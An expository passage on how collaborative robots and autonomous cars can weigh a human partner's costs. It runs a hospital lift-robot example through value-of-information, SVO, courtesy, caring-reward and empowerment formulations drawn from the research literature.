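Suppose the robot is in the basement in front of an open lift. If it leaves the lift to the nurse, its delivery arrives three minutes later. The probability that she needs the lift now is 0.4, and if she does and the robot takes it, she loses eight minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

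The robot also needs a partner weight, w, by which it multiplies her loss when comparing it with its own. If w is 1, a minute of her time counts as much as a minute of delay to the delivery. If w is 0, her time doesn't count. Taking the lift then has an expected cost of

0.4 × 8 × w = 3.2w,

while yielding costs 3. The robot should yield if 3.2w is greater than 3, which means a weight above about 0.94.

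Even at w = 1, yielding saves the team only 0.2 minutes on average, because in six cases out of ten the robot waits three minutes for a nurse who doesn't need the lift.

### Asking first

The robot could instead message the nurse's phone to ask whether she needs the lift. At w = 1, the robot yields if she says yes and rides if she says no. If asking takes 0.2 minutes, the expected delay is 0.2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4 minutes, less than half that of either choice without asking.

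For other weights, the robot has to work out what it would do if she said yes. It would yield only if her weighted loss, 8w, were greater than its own loss of 3, so the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + 0.4 × min(3, 8w). The table compares the three options.

| Partner weight | Take the lift | Yield without asking | Ask first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.0 | Take |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 3 | 1.4 | Take |
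| 0.6 | 1.92 | 3 | 1.4 | Ask |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 1.4 | Ask |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3 | 1.4 | Ask |

If w is below 0.375, the robot would take the lift even if the nurse said she needed it, so asking wastes twelve seconds. Information about a partner's dependence is useful only if it could change the decision. Decision theorists call the expected saving from having it the value of information. Here, that saving is 1.8 minutes at w = 1, before subtracting the time spent asking.

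With a weight between 0.375 and about 0.44, the robot would yield if it knew that she needed the lift, but finding out is not worth the effort. Such a robot can pass the changed-dependence test when the hospital's list of transport requests shows that she needs the lift, and still take the lift ahead of her whenever the list is out of date. A tester should therefore also check whether the robot tries to find out if she needs it.

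Above that range, asking is the best option however large the weight is. But the 0.2 minutes include only the robot's time. Ece Kamar's summary of her doctoral thesis, *Managing Helpful Behavior in Collaborative Activities of Heterogeneous Agent Groups*, lists interruption among the downsides of helping. If the message makes the nurse lose count of a set of doses and start again, she might lose two minutes. At w = 1, asking is worse than leaving her the lift if the interruption takes more than 1.6 minutes of her time.

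Asking also protects the team against a bad estimate. Suppose the robot assumes a probability of 0.3 that she will need the lift, but the scanning department is busy this morning and the true figure is 0.9. At w = 1, a robot that can't ask will take the lift, and the team loses an average of 7.2 minutes, compared with 3 if the robot yields and 2.9 if it asks first. With these numbers, asking is the best choice for any probability between 0.04 and about 0.93, so the robot needs only a rough estimate.

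### Putting a size on soft dependencies

The calculation also depends on the eight minutes, which measure how much the robot's ride would affect the nurse's work. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Keith Decker and Victor Lesser developed a framework for coordinating software agents that represents such effects as relations between tasks. One task "facilitates" another if doing it first makes the other quicker or improves its result, and "hinders" it if doing so makes the other slower or worse. Each relation includes numbers for the size of the effect. The robot's ride would hinder the nurse's trip to the scanner, and a message telling her when the lift will be free would facilitate it.

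Such numbers can settle whether to clear the lift for the porter's empty bed or warn the nurse about the wrong medicines first, a choice that the colours of an interdependence analysis left open. Suppose clearing the lift saves the porter two minutes, and that without a warning the nurse has a 0.05 probability of missing the mistake, which would then take an hour to sort out. The warning saves an average of three minutes, so it should come first, even though the porter's dependency is the hard one. If the mistake could also hurt a patient, the designer would have to decide how many minutes that harm is worth, because this can't be measured on the ward.

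### Helping with a plan one cannot see

The question about the lift has a yes-or-no answer, but the value of help often depends on how a partner intends to do their part, and participants in a shared plan usually know only their own part in detail. In an example from Kamar and colleagues, Alice and Bob are cooking for a dinner party. Alice is making the entrée when she learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She thinks Bob's appetizer may be stuffed mushrooms or a salad. If she spends too long looking for him, her own dish may be ruined.

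Participants in a joint persistent goal must report that the goal has become impossible, however much effort reporting takes, but Kamar and her co-authors let Alice keep quiet if Bob is probably making a salad. To decide, she needs a representation of what he might be doing, called a probabilistic recipe tree. A recipe is a way of carrying out an action. Some branches of the tree are steps that are all necessary, and others are alternatives, each with a probability. In their example, the appetizer is mushroom puffs with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise one of two salads. The tree covers nine possible dinners, including mushroom puffs followed by chicken in tomato sauce, which has a probability of 0.35.

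An agent uses the tree to estimate how likely the dinner is to succeed. It multiplies the chances of success for steps that are all necessary and takes a weighted average over alternatives. It can then calculate the dinner's expected value to the group and subtract the expected costs.

The tree also keeps the problem small enough to solve. Suppose there are three ways to do each action, three steps in each way and two levels of detail. A list of every combination would have on the order of 3⁹, or 19,683, entries, while the tree would have on the order of 9², or 81. An earlier system, Milind Tambe's STEAM, also weighed the benefits and drawbacks of telling a team something, but built a new decision tree for every message it considered.

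Kamar and colleagues use the recipe tree in three rules, which they illustrate with a shortage of tomatoes:

- **Helping:** Bob thinks Alice may be making tomato sauce, and he knows there are no fresh tomatoes. He compares the expected value of the dinner with and without a trip to the market, including what the trip costs, and goes if the value is higher with it.
- **Informing:** Bob predicts what Alice would cook if she knew about the tomatoes. He tells her if the improvement is worth more than the cost of telling her.
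- **Asking:** Alice considers every answer Bob might give and what she would cook after each. She asks if the average improvement is worth more than the cost of asking.

In simplified notation, an agent asks if

Σ P(o) × [EU(new plan; o) − EU(old plan; o)] > cost of asking.

Here o is a possible answer, P(o) is its probability, and EU is the expected value to the group once the agent knows o. If an answer leaves the plan unchanged, the two terms are equal, so that answer adds nothing to the sum. For the lift robot at w = 1, the old plan is to yield. A yes changes nothing, and a no, which has a probability of 0.6, saves three minutes. The sum is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, the same value of information as before.

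Kamar and colleagues tested the rules in Colored Trails, a computer game in which players cross a board of coloured squares to reach goals. To move onto a square, a player gives up a chip of that colour. Some squares could turn into traps, and only one of the two players, the observer, could see them. The observer could give chips to its partner or tell it where the traps were, and the partner could ask. Reaching the main goal earned 100 points and each smaller goal earned 10. Each player's score also depended on the other's, so both had a reason to cooperate. The players were programs, and each reported average covered 500 games.

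In the first set of games, Kamar and colleagues compared the helping rule with giving away a random chip and with never giving any. The rule did significantly better than both when the observer knew which chips its partner held. When the observer was very uncertain about its partner's chips, the rule's score differed significantly from that of never helping at only one of the costs they tried. The observer had the same chips to give in both conditions, but when it didn't know what its partner lacked, it could rarely choose one that made a difference.

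In the second set, they compared the rules for informing and asking with two fixed habits, always reporting the traps and never communicating. Both rules did at least as well as either habit at every cost and level of uncertainty. Informing worked best when the observer had a good model of its partner and could predict which traps would matter to that partner. Asking did well when traps were frequent, because the partner expected trouble and knew its own route.

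These results suggest that a robot should let the nurse do the asking when she is the one who knows what she needs. But the asker also needs a realistic idea of how often things change. Kamar and colleagues point out that an agent that wrongly believes the world is uncertain will keep asking needlessly, and one that expects no changes will fail to ask when it should. The game also left out the burden of repeated questions, which had tired Fong's volunteers.

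Kamar and her co-authors also assume that agents know or can estimate the value, cost and chance of success of each action, and that they tell each other the truth. In Colored Trails, the rules of the game supply the values. On a ward, the robot would have to estimate how much a nurse gains if it takes a blood sample for her, and she may not know until she sees how the morning goes.

### Planning around a person's next moves

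If the robot and the nurse both need the lift at the same time, one of them has to wait. A robot that could predict when she would need it might avoid the conflict by making its trip earlier or later. Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti, in *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, describe a planner for household robots that keeps several hypotheses about what a person will do and avoids situations the person would not want. Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation*, apply the same general idea to resources that people and robots share.

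In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot shares a building with the commander of a search-and-rescue operation. There are two medical kits. The commander needs one to treat casualties, and the robot sometimes needs one too. The robot and the commander have independent goals, so their relationship is weaker than Alice and Bob's in the shared dinner example. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that people would still expect their own plans to have priority, and that the robot should preserve the commander's plan even if another arrangement would suit the robot better.

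The robot lists the goals the commander might have, then watches what he does and gives more probability to the goals that best explain his actions. In the hospital, for example, a nurse who releases the brakes on a bed is more likely to be taking a patient somewhere than giving an injection. For each possible goal, the robot works out the best plan and when that plan would use each kit. It combines these into a resource profile, which gives the probability that someone will be using each kit at each moment.

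The robot then chooses the plan with the lowest value of

k₁ × (cost of its actions) + k₂ × (overlap with the person's use) − k₃ × (chance that what it needs will be in place).

The three constants determine how much each part counts. The robot calculates the overlap by adding up the commander's probability of using a kit at every moment when the robot's own plan would use that kit. The third part is there because people move things, so the robot may plan to pick up a kit in a room where the commander will probably leave it.

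To see how a profile could help the lift robot, suppose the nurse needs the lift with probability 0.7 now and 0.1 in three minutes. With w = 1 and the same eight-minute loss as before, riding now has an expected loss of 5.6 minutes. Waiting three minutes and then riding has an expected loss of 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 minutes, so the robot should wait.

Chakraborti and colleagues give examples of three kinds of behaviour that their planner produces, including compromise and opportunism. In the compromise example, the robot expects the commander to use one kit from step 7 to step 12, so it makes a longer trip to fetch the other. If the robot can plan further ahead, it acts opportunistically: it stands still for thirteen steps and then picks up the first kit, which the commander has meanwhile carried to a room near it. The robot finishes at step 19 instead of step 12 but takes only six actions, and their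 model has no penalty for waiting. A hospital robot with a deadline would need a penalty for every minute it stands still, or it might wait too long for a good time to use the lift.

The third behaviour is negotiation. The robot plans to borrow the commander's kit and return it, and asks, "Can you please not use medkit1 from time 7 to 9?" If he refuses, it can fall back on a compromise.

The planner was tested on 360 randomly generated problems with a simulated commander. The tests varied how many goals the robot considered possible, from 2 to 11, and how many of the commander's actions it saw before planning, from 1 to 5. The table shows what happened when the robot could plan further ahead.

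| Steps the robot could plan ahead | Average cost of its plan | Actual conflicts | Average estimated chance that what it needed would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 53.3% | 1.0 |
| 13 | 5.6 | 11.9% | 0.48 |
| 16 | 4.53 | 6.6% | 0.25 |

With ten steps, the robot did no better than with the plan that minimised its cost alone. Both had a cost of 9.0 and led to conflict 53.3 per cent of the time. With sixteen steps, it avoided most conflicts and its plans had a lower cost, because it had time to let the commander finish. But these longer plans relied on the commander leaving a kit in a convenient place, and the robot's estimate of the chance of this had fallen to 0.25 (last column).

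When Chakraborti and colleagues changed the constants to put much more emphasis on having what the robot needed in place, its plans had a higher cost and actual conflicts rose from 21.3 to 27.5 per cent. They call these plans conservative, but the caution served the robot's needs. A designer who wants to protect the nurse has to increase k₂, the constant for the overlap with her plans.

The robot did worse as the number of possible goals increased and better as it saw more of the commander's actions. But in every problem the commander's real goal was among those the robot considered, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the robot leaves out the real goal. If a nurse needs the lift to fetch equipment for an emergency, and the robot's list includes only scans and discharges, its profile may show the lift as free just when she needs it. The simulated commander also never changed his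 plan because of the robot, though Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt. A nurse who noticed that the robot always waited until ten past ten might start using the lift then too.

In the opportunism example, the robot benefits from what the commander was going to do anyway. It could also create such an opportunity for him. In a 2015 paper, Chakraborti and several of the same colleagues call this "planning for serendipity", because the person benefits from something they neither asked for nor expected. A hospital robot going up to the ward with an empty tray could bring along the wheelchair that a nurse will probably need at noon. She might miss it and go to the basement for another one, so the robot should bring a spare chair rather than move the one she was planning to use. At worst, the robot will then have made an unnecessary detour.

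Commercial fleets also face conflicts over shared equipment, mostly between robots. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* lists lifts first among the things robots compete for, followed by parking spots, chargers, tool heads and carts. Open-RMF is open-source software for coordinating robots from different manufacturers. In Chakravarty's example, one robot can charge at either of two stations and another can use only the second. If the first robot reports both options to a reservation service, the service can send it to the first station, leaving the second free for the other robot. The same method could give the lift to a nurse with a bed ahead of a colleague who can take the stairs, as long as someone enters the nurses' requests as well as the robots'.

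### Keeping a commitment when a better offer comes

Besides deciding whether to do something extra for a partner, the robot may have to decide whether to keep a promise it has already made. Suppose it has agreed to collect medicines for a ward at eleven, and another department then offers it a more valuable job at the same time. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, use the example of a systems administrator who has agreed to upgrade an operating system and then gets the chance to hear a Nobel laureate speak. The team can probably manage if one person goes to the lecture, but if everyone goes, nobody does the upgrade and they all lose.

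Glass and Grosz studied this problem with SPIRE, a simulation in which a team of software agents does a set of tasks every week. Each agent earns income from its own tasks and sometimes receives an outside offer that conflicts with a task it has accepted. If it takes the offer, the team shares the cost of the broken commitment equally, and that cost is higher if no other agent is free to replace it.

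In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) ran SPIRE with 60 agents for 52 simulated weeks. Team tasks were worth between 5 and 100, and outside offers between 100 and 195. An agent that left a team task for an offer bore only a sixtieth of the team's loss, so one that considered only its immediate income would have had a strong reason to accept nearly every offer.

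The agents had two further reasons to keep their commitments. One was future income. Under a ranking policy, the most reliable agents received the most valuable tasks, and breaking a commitment lowered an agent's score by 1 if another agent replaced it and by 5 if none could. Under a discount policy, an unreliable agent was paid less for some of its tasks. An agent estimated its income for the following week, F, and multiplied it by δ/(1 − δ) to represent all later weeks, with a higher δ giving future income more weight.

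The other reason was what Glass and Grosz call brownie points, an agent's private measure of how responsible a team member it has been. It gains points when it turns down an offer and loses them when it breaks a commitment. The loss is greater if the abandoned task was valuable and smaller if the offer was. The agent combines its points with its estimated income as follows:

U = (1 − b) × income + b × brownie points.

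Before combining income and brownie points, the agent divides each by the larger of its values under the two options, so that both are on the same scale. The number b is the agent's level of social consciousness. For example, if accepting an offer gives an agent an income of 100 and 45 brownie points, while refusing gives it 95 and 50, it accepts when b is less than a third and refuses when b is more.

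This weight differs from the partner weight in the lift example because brownie points measure the agent's own record rather than directly measuring what a partner loses.

Under the ranking policy, agents earned most when they all used a b of 0.1 and a δ of 0.4. With lower values they left so often that the costs to the team outweighed the income from outside offers, and with higher values they turned down too many profitable offers. Glass and Grosz similarly found that an intermediate level of social consciousness can give better results than an extreme commitment to the group.

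Under the discount policy, the best value of b was zero. The agents could predict more accurately how breaking a commitment would affect their pay, and the best δ was 0.85, so they already weighted the future heavily. Grosz and colleagues suggest that social consciousness helps most when agents are very uncertain about future offers and tasks. In the ranking experiments, an agent had to guess how many others would break their commitments, and caring about its record seems to have partly compensated for its poor guesses.

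The supply of replacements also affected agents' decisions. Under the ranking policy, when there was one outside offer for every ten tasks, an agent with an offer almost always had someone to replace it. When there were three offers for every four tasks, no replacement was available in 48 per cent of cases, and agents accepted a smaller share of their offers. They may have stayed out of consideration, because the team depended on them more, but self-interest could also explain it, because leaving without a replacement carried a larger penalty. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the agent's penalty the same and change only how much its absence harmed the others.

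Grosz and colleagues also mixed responsible agents (b = 0.1) with agents that ignored brownie points. In uniform teams, the agents that ignored brownie points earned less than the responsible ones. In mixed teams, they earned slightly more, because they kept all the income from outside offers while the responsible agents kept the shared costs down. Everyone's income rose as the proportion of responsible agents increased. Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers would have little incentive to build less responsible agents, since the gain is so small. That may not reassure a hospital whose departments buy their own robots, because each department could still gain a little by choosing a less responsible one. A hospital can avoid this problem by setting the same weights in every robot.

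Breaking a commitment can also be the most helpful thing to do. Grosz and colleagues mention an agent that abandons a routine backup to help another computer recover from a crash. But every outside offer in their experiments was a job for one agent alone, so they never tested an agent that left one partner to help another. Brownie points would work badly in that case, because an agent loses them for breaking a commitment even when it leaves to help someone. If the lift robot abandoned a delivery of clean sheets to carry blood to an operating theatre, it would lose points, though fewer than if it had left for a less valuable job.

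## Putting a partner's costs into the agent's objective

Brownie points reward an agent for its own record of keeping commitments. A designer can instead put the partner's losses into the quantity the agent tries to minimise, as the partner weight did for the nurse and the lift. This doesn't require an agreed plan, so it also works between strangers, such as a self-driving car and the driver whose lane it needs to join.

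In the 1970s, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed that people often adjust the payoffs a situation gives them to account for the other person's payoffs, then act on the adjusted payoffs. They called this adjustment a transformation. The lift robot's partner weight is a transformation because it adds the nurse's lost minutes to the robot's own. Designers have tried several transformations, which differ in how much of the partner's loss they count and what they compare it with.

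### An angle between self and other

Psychologists use the term social value orientation, or SVO, for how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It can take the form of an angle, φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use the angle to combine the rewards of two drivers:

g₁ = cos(φ₁) × r₁ + sin(φ₁) × r₂

Here r₁ is the first driver's own reward, for things like progress and comfort, r₂ is the other driver's reward, and g₁ is the total the first driver tries to maximise. For angles between −90° and 90°, only the ratio of the sine to the cosine affects which action is best, so the partner weight is tan φ.

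| Angle | Name | Partner weight |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −1 |
| 0° | Egoistic | 0 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 1 |
| 90° | Altruistic | Only the other's reward counts |

When the lift robot couldn't ask, it yielded if the weight it gave to its partner's costs was above about 0.94. That weight corresponds to an angle of about 43°, so a prosocial robot would only just yield. A competitive agent tries to increase its lead over the other, as the rival courier's robot did when it held the lift on the top floor.

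Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict human drivers. Their software calculates the path another driver would take at each of several angles, then finds the angle whose path best matches the driver's actual movement. In tests on 92 merges recorded on a US highway, this reduced the error in predicted positions by 25 per cent compared with a model that treated other cars as moving obstacles. Assuming that every driver was egoistic reduced the error by only 5 per cent.

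In one of these merges, a driver at first leaves no gap, drops back a few seconds later to let the other car in, and then closes up again. The estimated angle goes from egoistic to more prosocial and back, so quickly that it seems to describe the manoeuvre better than the driver's personality.

Better predictions aren't evidence that a car with a larger angle treats people better. In a simulated left turn, the self-driving car waits for two egoistic drivers to pass and then turns in front of an altruistic one, who slows down for it. The altruistic driver is the considerate one. The self-driving car's own angle is set separately. Schwarting and colleagues suggest letting the user choose it or having the software change it with the situation, for example by making the car more competitive when it merges.

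Other designers restrict the car's angle so that the car takes people into account. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) keeps it between 0° and 90° so that the car will yield to a pedestrian to avoid danger. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) caps it at 45°, so the car never gives the other driver's term more weight than its own. According to *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), neither extreme is best for traffic as a whole. This makes sense, since a car at 90° has no reason of its own to reach its destination.

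### The weight people use with a partner

An experiment in *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough idea of how much weight people put on a partner's effort when they share a task. Twelve pairs of strangers took part, with partners standing on opposite sides of a flat touch screen. One person dragged a ball to either of two gaps in an on-screen wall, and the other dragged it from there to the far corner. Barriers made some routes longer than others, so the first person's choice of gap determined how far both of them had to move.

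Someone who cared only about their own effort would always choose the gap closer to them, and someone who cared only about their partner's would always choose the farther one. Most people did neither:

| Situation | What the first person usually did | Average share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| The farther gap made the total route shorter | Chose the farther gap | 97% |
| The closer gap made the total route shorter | Chose the closer gap | 85% |
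| Both gaps gave the same total | Chose the farther gap | 79% |

These choices fit a partner weight of about 1, or an SVO angle of about 45°, with ties going to the partner. Other participants, who did the whole task alone, tended to choose the closer gap when the totals were equal, which suggests that people in pairs weren't just planning the whole route as if they were alone. The preference for the shorter joint route also held when only one member of each pair ever made the choice, so people weren't choosing it just because they expected the favour back.

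The experimenters told each pair that they had a shared goal, which a driver and a merging car don't have. Taking a longer route also required only a little more movement of one hand. In *Coordination coefficiency in social interaction*, Weigelt, Török and colleagues moved the task from a screen to a real-life setting in a pilot study with thirty people. People also need to see what their partner is doing. In her doctoral thesis, Török (2021) asked participants to choose the same object as a remote partner without communication or feedback, and only some of them chose the option with the lowest joint cost.

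### Paying only for the inconvenience one causes

A partner weight makes an agent count all of a partner's costs, including those the agent didn't cause. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) count only the extra cost that a self-driving car imposes. They argue that selfish objectives became more of a problem as cars got better at predicting people. A selfish car that just stays out of people's way may not bother anyone, but one that can predict that a driver will brake can gain by cutting in.

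Their car minimises

C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt).

C_self is the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and progress towards its goal. C_H is the human driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is what it would have been in some alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C_H and C_alt matters. If the driver is better off than in the alternative, the courtesy term is zero, so the car gets no credit for the improvement. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

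In their simulations, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap when it merged in front of a human driver, and the driver braked less. When the driver started out faster, the courteous car merged behind instead.

The result can depend heavily on the alternative. Sun and colleagues consider three, in which the car is absent, is there only to help the driver, or carries on with what it was doing. At the lift, suppose the nurse waits nine minutes if the robot rides, one minute if it leaves the lift for her to call, and not at all if it sends the lift up before she reaches the doors. Leaving the lift delays the delivery by three minutes, and sending it up delays it by three and a half. With λ = 1, the robot's total costs are as follows.

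| Alternative | Her wait in that case | Ride | Leave the lift | Send it up | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot isn't there | 1 | 8 | 3 | 3.5 | Leave it |
| The robot is there only to help her | 0 | 9 | 4 | 3.5 | Send it up |
| The robot carries on into the lift | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | Ride |

With the same weight, the robot shows restraint under the first alternative, gives impelled help under the second and ignores her under the third. Increasing the weight wouldn't change the third result, because she is no worse off than if the robot had carried on. A hospital whose robots always take the lift could therefore use this baseline to conclude that the robots never inconvenience anyone.

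Sun and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation where a human driver wants to turn right as a self-driving car approaches from the left. If the alternative is that the car keeps its speed, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car goes first. Under either of the other two alternatives, the car brakes and lets the driver turn.

The second alternative also removes the difference between courtesy and an ordinary partner weight. Nobody can be better off than in their best case, so the courtesy term reaches its floor of zero only in that case. The car therefore ranks its options as if it counted the driver's whole cost. This can make the car help a great deal. In another simulation, an obstacle blocks the self-driving car's lane, so it has to pass in the oncoming lane. With a high enough weight, the car first backs up to block the vehicle behind it, so that neither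 gets in the oncoming driver's way. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on a real road. It also holds up the vehicle behind, whose costs the car doesn't count.

They also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They used 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway to estimate what drivers seemed to be minimising, with and without a courtesy term. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones on 53 further lane changes. This suggests that people consider the inconvenience they cause others, at least when changing lanes.

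### Returning the key

A robot can also affect people after it has finished, by the state in which it leaves things. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose a reward for agents that learn by trial and error. While the agent works, it receives only its own reward, r₁, multiplied by a constant, α₁. When it finishes, in a state s′, it receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

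Each V describes what another agent might be trying to achieve, and V(s′) is how well that agent could expect to do from s′. P(V) is the probability that the description is right, so the sum averages over what others may want. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1, α₂ is the partner weight.

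They used a simulated workshop to test a version for agents that act at the same time. Two agents each have to make a box, but the factory is locked and there is only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules, while the first learned what to do under different weights.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
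| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other use the key first |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it at any weight above 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent does this only at a weight above 1, when it values the other's reward more than its own. The total stays at −58.

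A designer can also replace the average with another way of combining people's interests. In one of the paper's examples, several agents take turns with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it maximises the outcome for the worst-off agent, it moves the doll closer to whoever is farthest away. A third version, much like the courtesy term, gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. The agent then leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

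An agent with this reward may fail the changed-dependence test. If it has no information about whether anyone is coming, it learns to return the key every time, like the robot that pauses at every lift.

The reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish. The agent receives the penalty for leaving others worse off only when it stops, so it may put off stopping. A robot penalised for the nurse's delay only when it leaves the lift might stay inside. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every step gives the agent a negative reward, it doesn't discount the future and it can always finish.

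### Keeping a person's options open

All these formulas require some estimate of what the other person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, try to do without one by having the agent increase the person's power to act, whatever they decide to do with it. They measure this power by a quantity called empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of actions the person might take from the present state s, and S_T is the state they end up in after T steps. I is the mutual information between A and S_T, which measures how much the actions determine the final state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among their actions. If the actions fully determine the final state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in T steps.

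In a hospital with eight floors, a nurse moving a bed can reach all eight when the lift is free, which gives her log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. When the robot is using the lift, she can reach only the floor she is on, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A nurse without a bed can still take the stairs, so she loses only the floors she can't climb to in time. The measure therefore separates hard dependencies from soft ones without a list of each person's needs.

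Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's ordinary reward. They tested this in a simulation where heavy blocks surround a person in the middle of a grid and an assistant can move the blocks. They compared their assistant with others that try to infer where the person wants to go.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
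|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the space the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block and gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this but took longer, because it cleared routes that the person didn't need. Du and colleagues also report that a simplified version helped real people land a simulated spacecraft more often.

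A robot that protects the nurse's empowerment would give way to her at the lift in both runs of the changed-dependence test, because she would lose access to the same floors whether she is taking a patient to a scan or has only stopped to adjust a drip. This protects her from a robot that has misjudged her plans, but it makes the hospital's deliveries late whenever she wasn't going anywhere.

Helping one person in this way can also take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. They measure the harm as how much less empowerment a bystander has with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In simulated grids with a user, a bystander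 and an assistant that could move boxes, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions.

The assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective with its own weight. Yang and colleagues write down such an objective but don't train an assistant on it. The people in their simulations also followed fixed policies, whereas a colleague who kept losing meeting rooms would probably start booking them earlier.

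### Who sets the weight, and in what units

Whoever sets the weight usually has an interest in it. If passengers can choose their car's angle, many will choose a low one, because they save time and the inconvenience falls on other drivers. Designers could instead learn the weight from how people drive, but Sun and colleagues warn that this weight would reflect human driving, which may not be what we want from a car. They suggest that cars without passengers could be more courteous than people are. For the lift robot, the hospital is a better choice to set the weight than the department that owns the robot, because the hospital is responsible for both the late delivery and the late patient.

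The agent's behaviour often depends little on the exact weight it gives to a partner's costs. In the experiment with the key, every weight between 0.011 and 1 led to the same behaviour, and a lift robot that can ask first does the same thing at any weight above about 0.44. A hospital most needs to rule out extreme weights.

The units are harder to get right. If the robot's software recorded its own delay in minutes and the nurse's in seconds, the same angle would give her time sixty times too much weight, and the threshold for yielding would fall from 43° to less than 1°. A programmer can correct that, but there is no such conversion between a nurse's lost minutes and a patient's pain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find. Looking after whoever is worst off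 doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent still has to compare people to identify that person.

In one of their examples, three agents are walking to an exit, and one of them loses 20 points whenever somebody crosses its garden. At a weight of 1, the first agent walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, and the third agent has to take the longer route as well. Someone who is easily upset, or says they are, can therefore end up controlling where everyone else goes. A hospital could limit this by using its existing categories, such as emergency, urgent and routine, and publicly deciding how many minutes of delay each is worth. These values would still be judgements, but staff could see them and object.

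### Misjudged needs and false claims

An agent can give its partner's costs a reasonable weight and still measure the wrong costs. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* points out that game-theoretic models of driving assume people rationally maximise their utility, so their predictions depend heavily on what the modeller includes in that utility. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes two cars that will pass a merge point 0.2 metres apart if neither changes speed. A model that includes no preference for keeping a gap would predict that both drivers hold their speed. Real drivers on three Dutch highways merged with average headways of 12.6 to 36.1 metres, including the length of the car in front. A courteous car using the model without that preference would calculate that it had caused no inconvenience, however large its λ, even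 while the driver behind it was braking hard.

The robot can guard against such mistakes by asking people what they want, or by protecting their options when it is unsure. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment assistance, because goal inference was faster when it worked and the empowerment assistant would have moved the block that stopped the person.

People may also take advantage of an agent that reliably gives way. Schwarting and colleagues note that cautious self-driving cars are vulnerable to aggressive drivers. In 2018 the economist Adam Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would step out in front of self-driving cars because they could count on the cars to stop. He thought this might be good for pedestrians, so whether it is exploitation depends partly on whose interests one puts first.

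Suppose the hospital staff learn that pressing a button always makes the robot leave the lift, and soon only three in ten presses come from someone who would really lose eight minutes by waiting. Each time the robot yields, it then loses three minutes to save staff an average of 2.4, so at w = 1 it should ignore the button. The nurse with a patient would then have to wait because her colleagues pressed the button when they didn't need to.

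When some people press the button too often, the robot should keep the weight it gives their needs and lower its estimate of the probability that a press signals a real need. If it lowered the weight instead, it would also discount their needs when they are plainly real. The robot can then look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as an entry in the list of transport requests or a bed in front of the doors. Managers can also talk to the staff about the button, which is probably more effective than anything the robot could do.

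### Robots that never get to move

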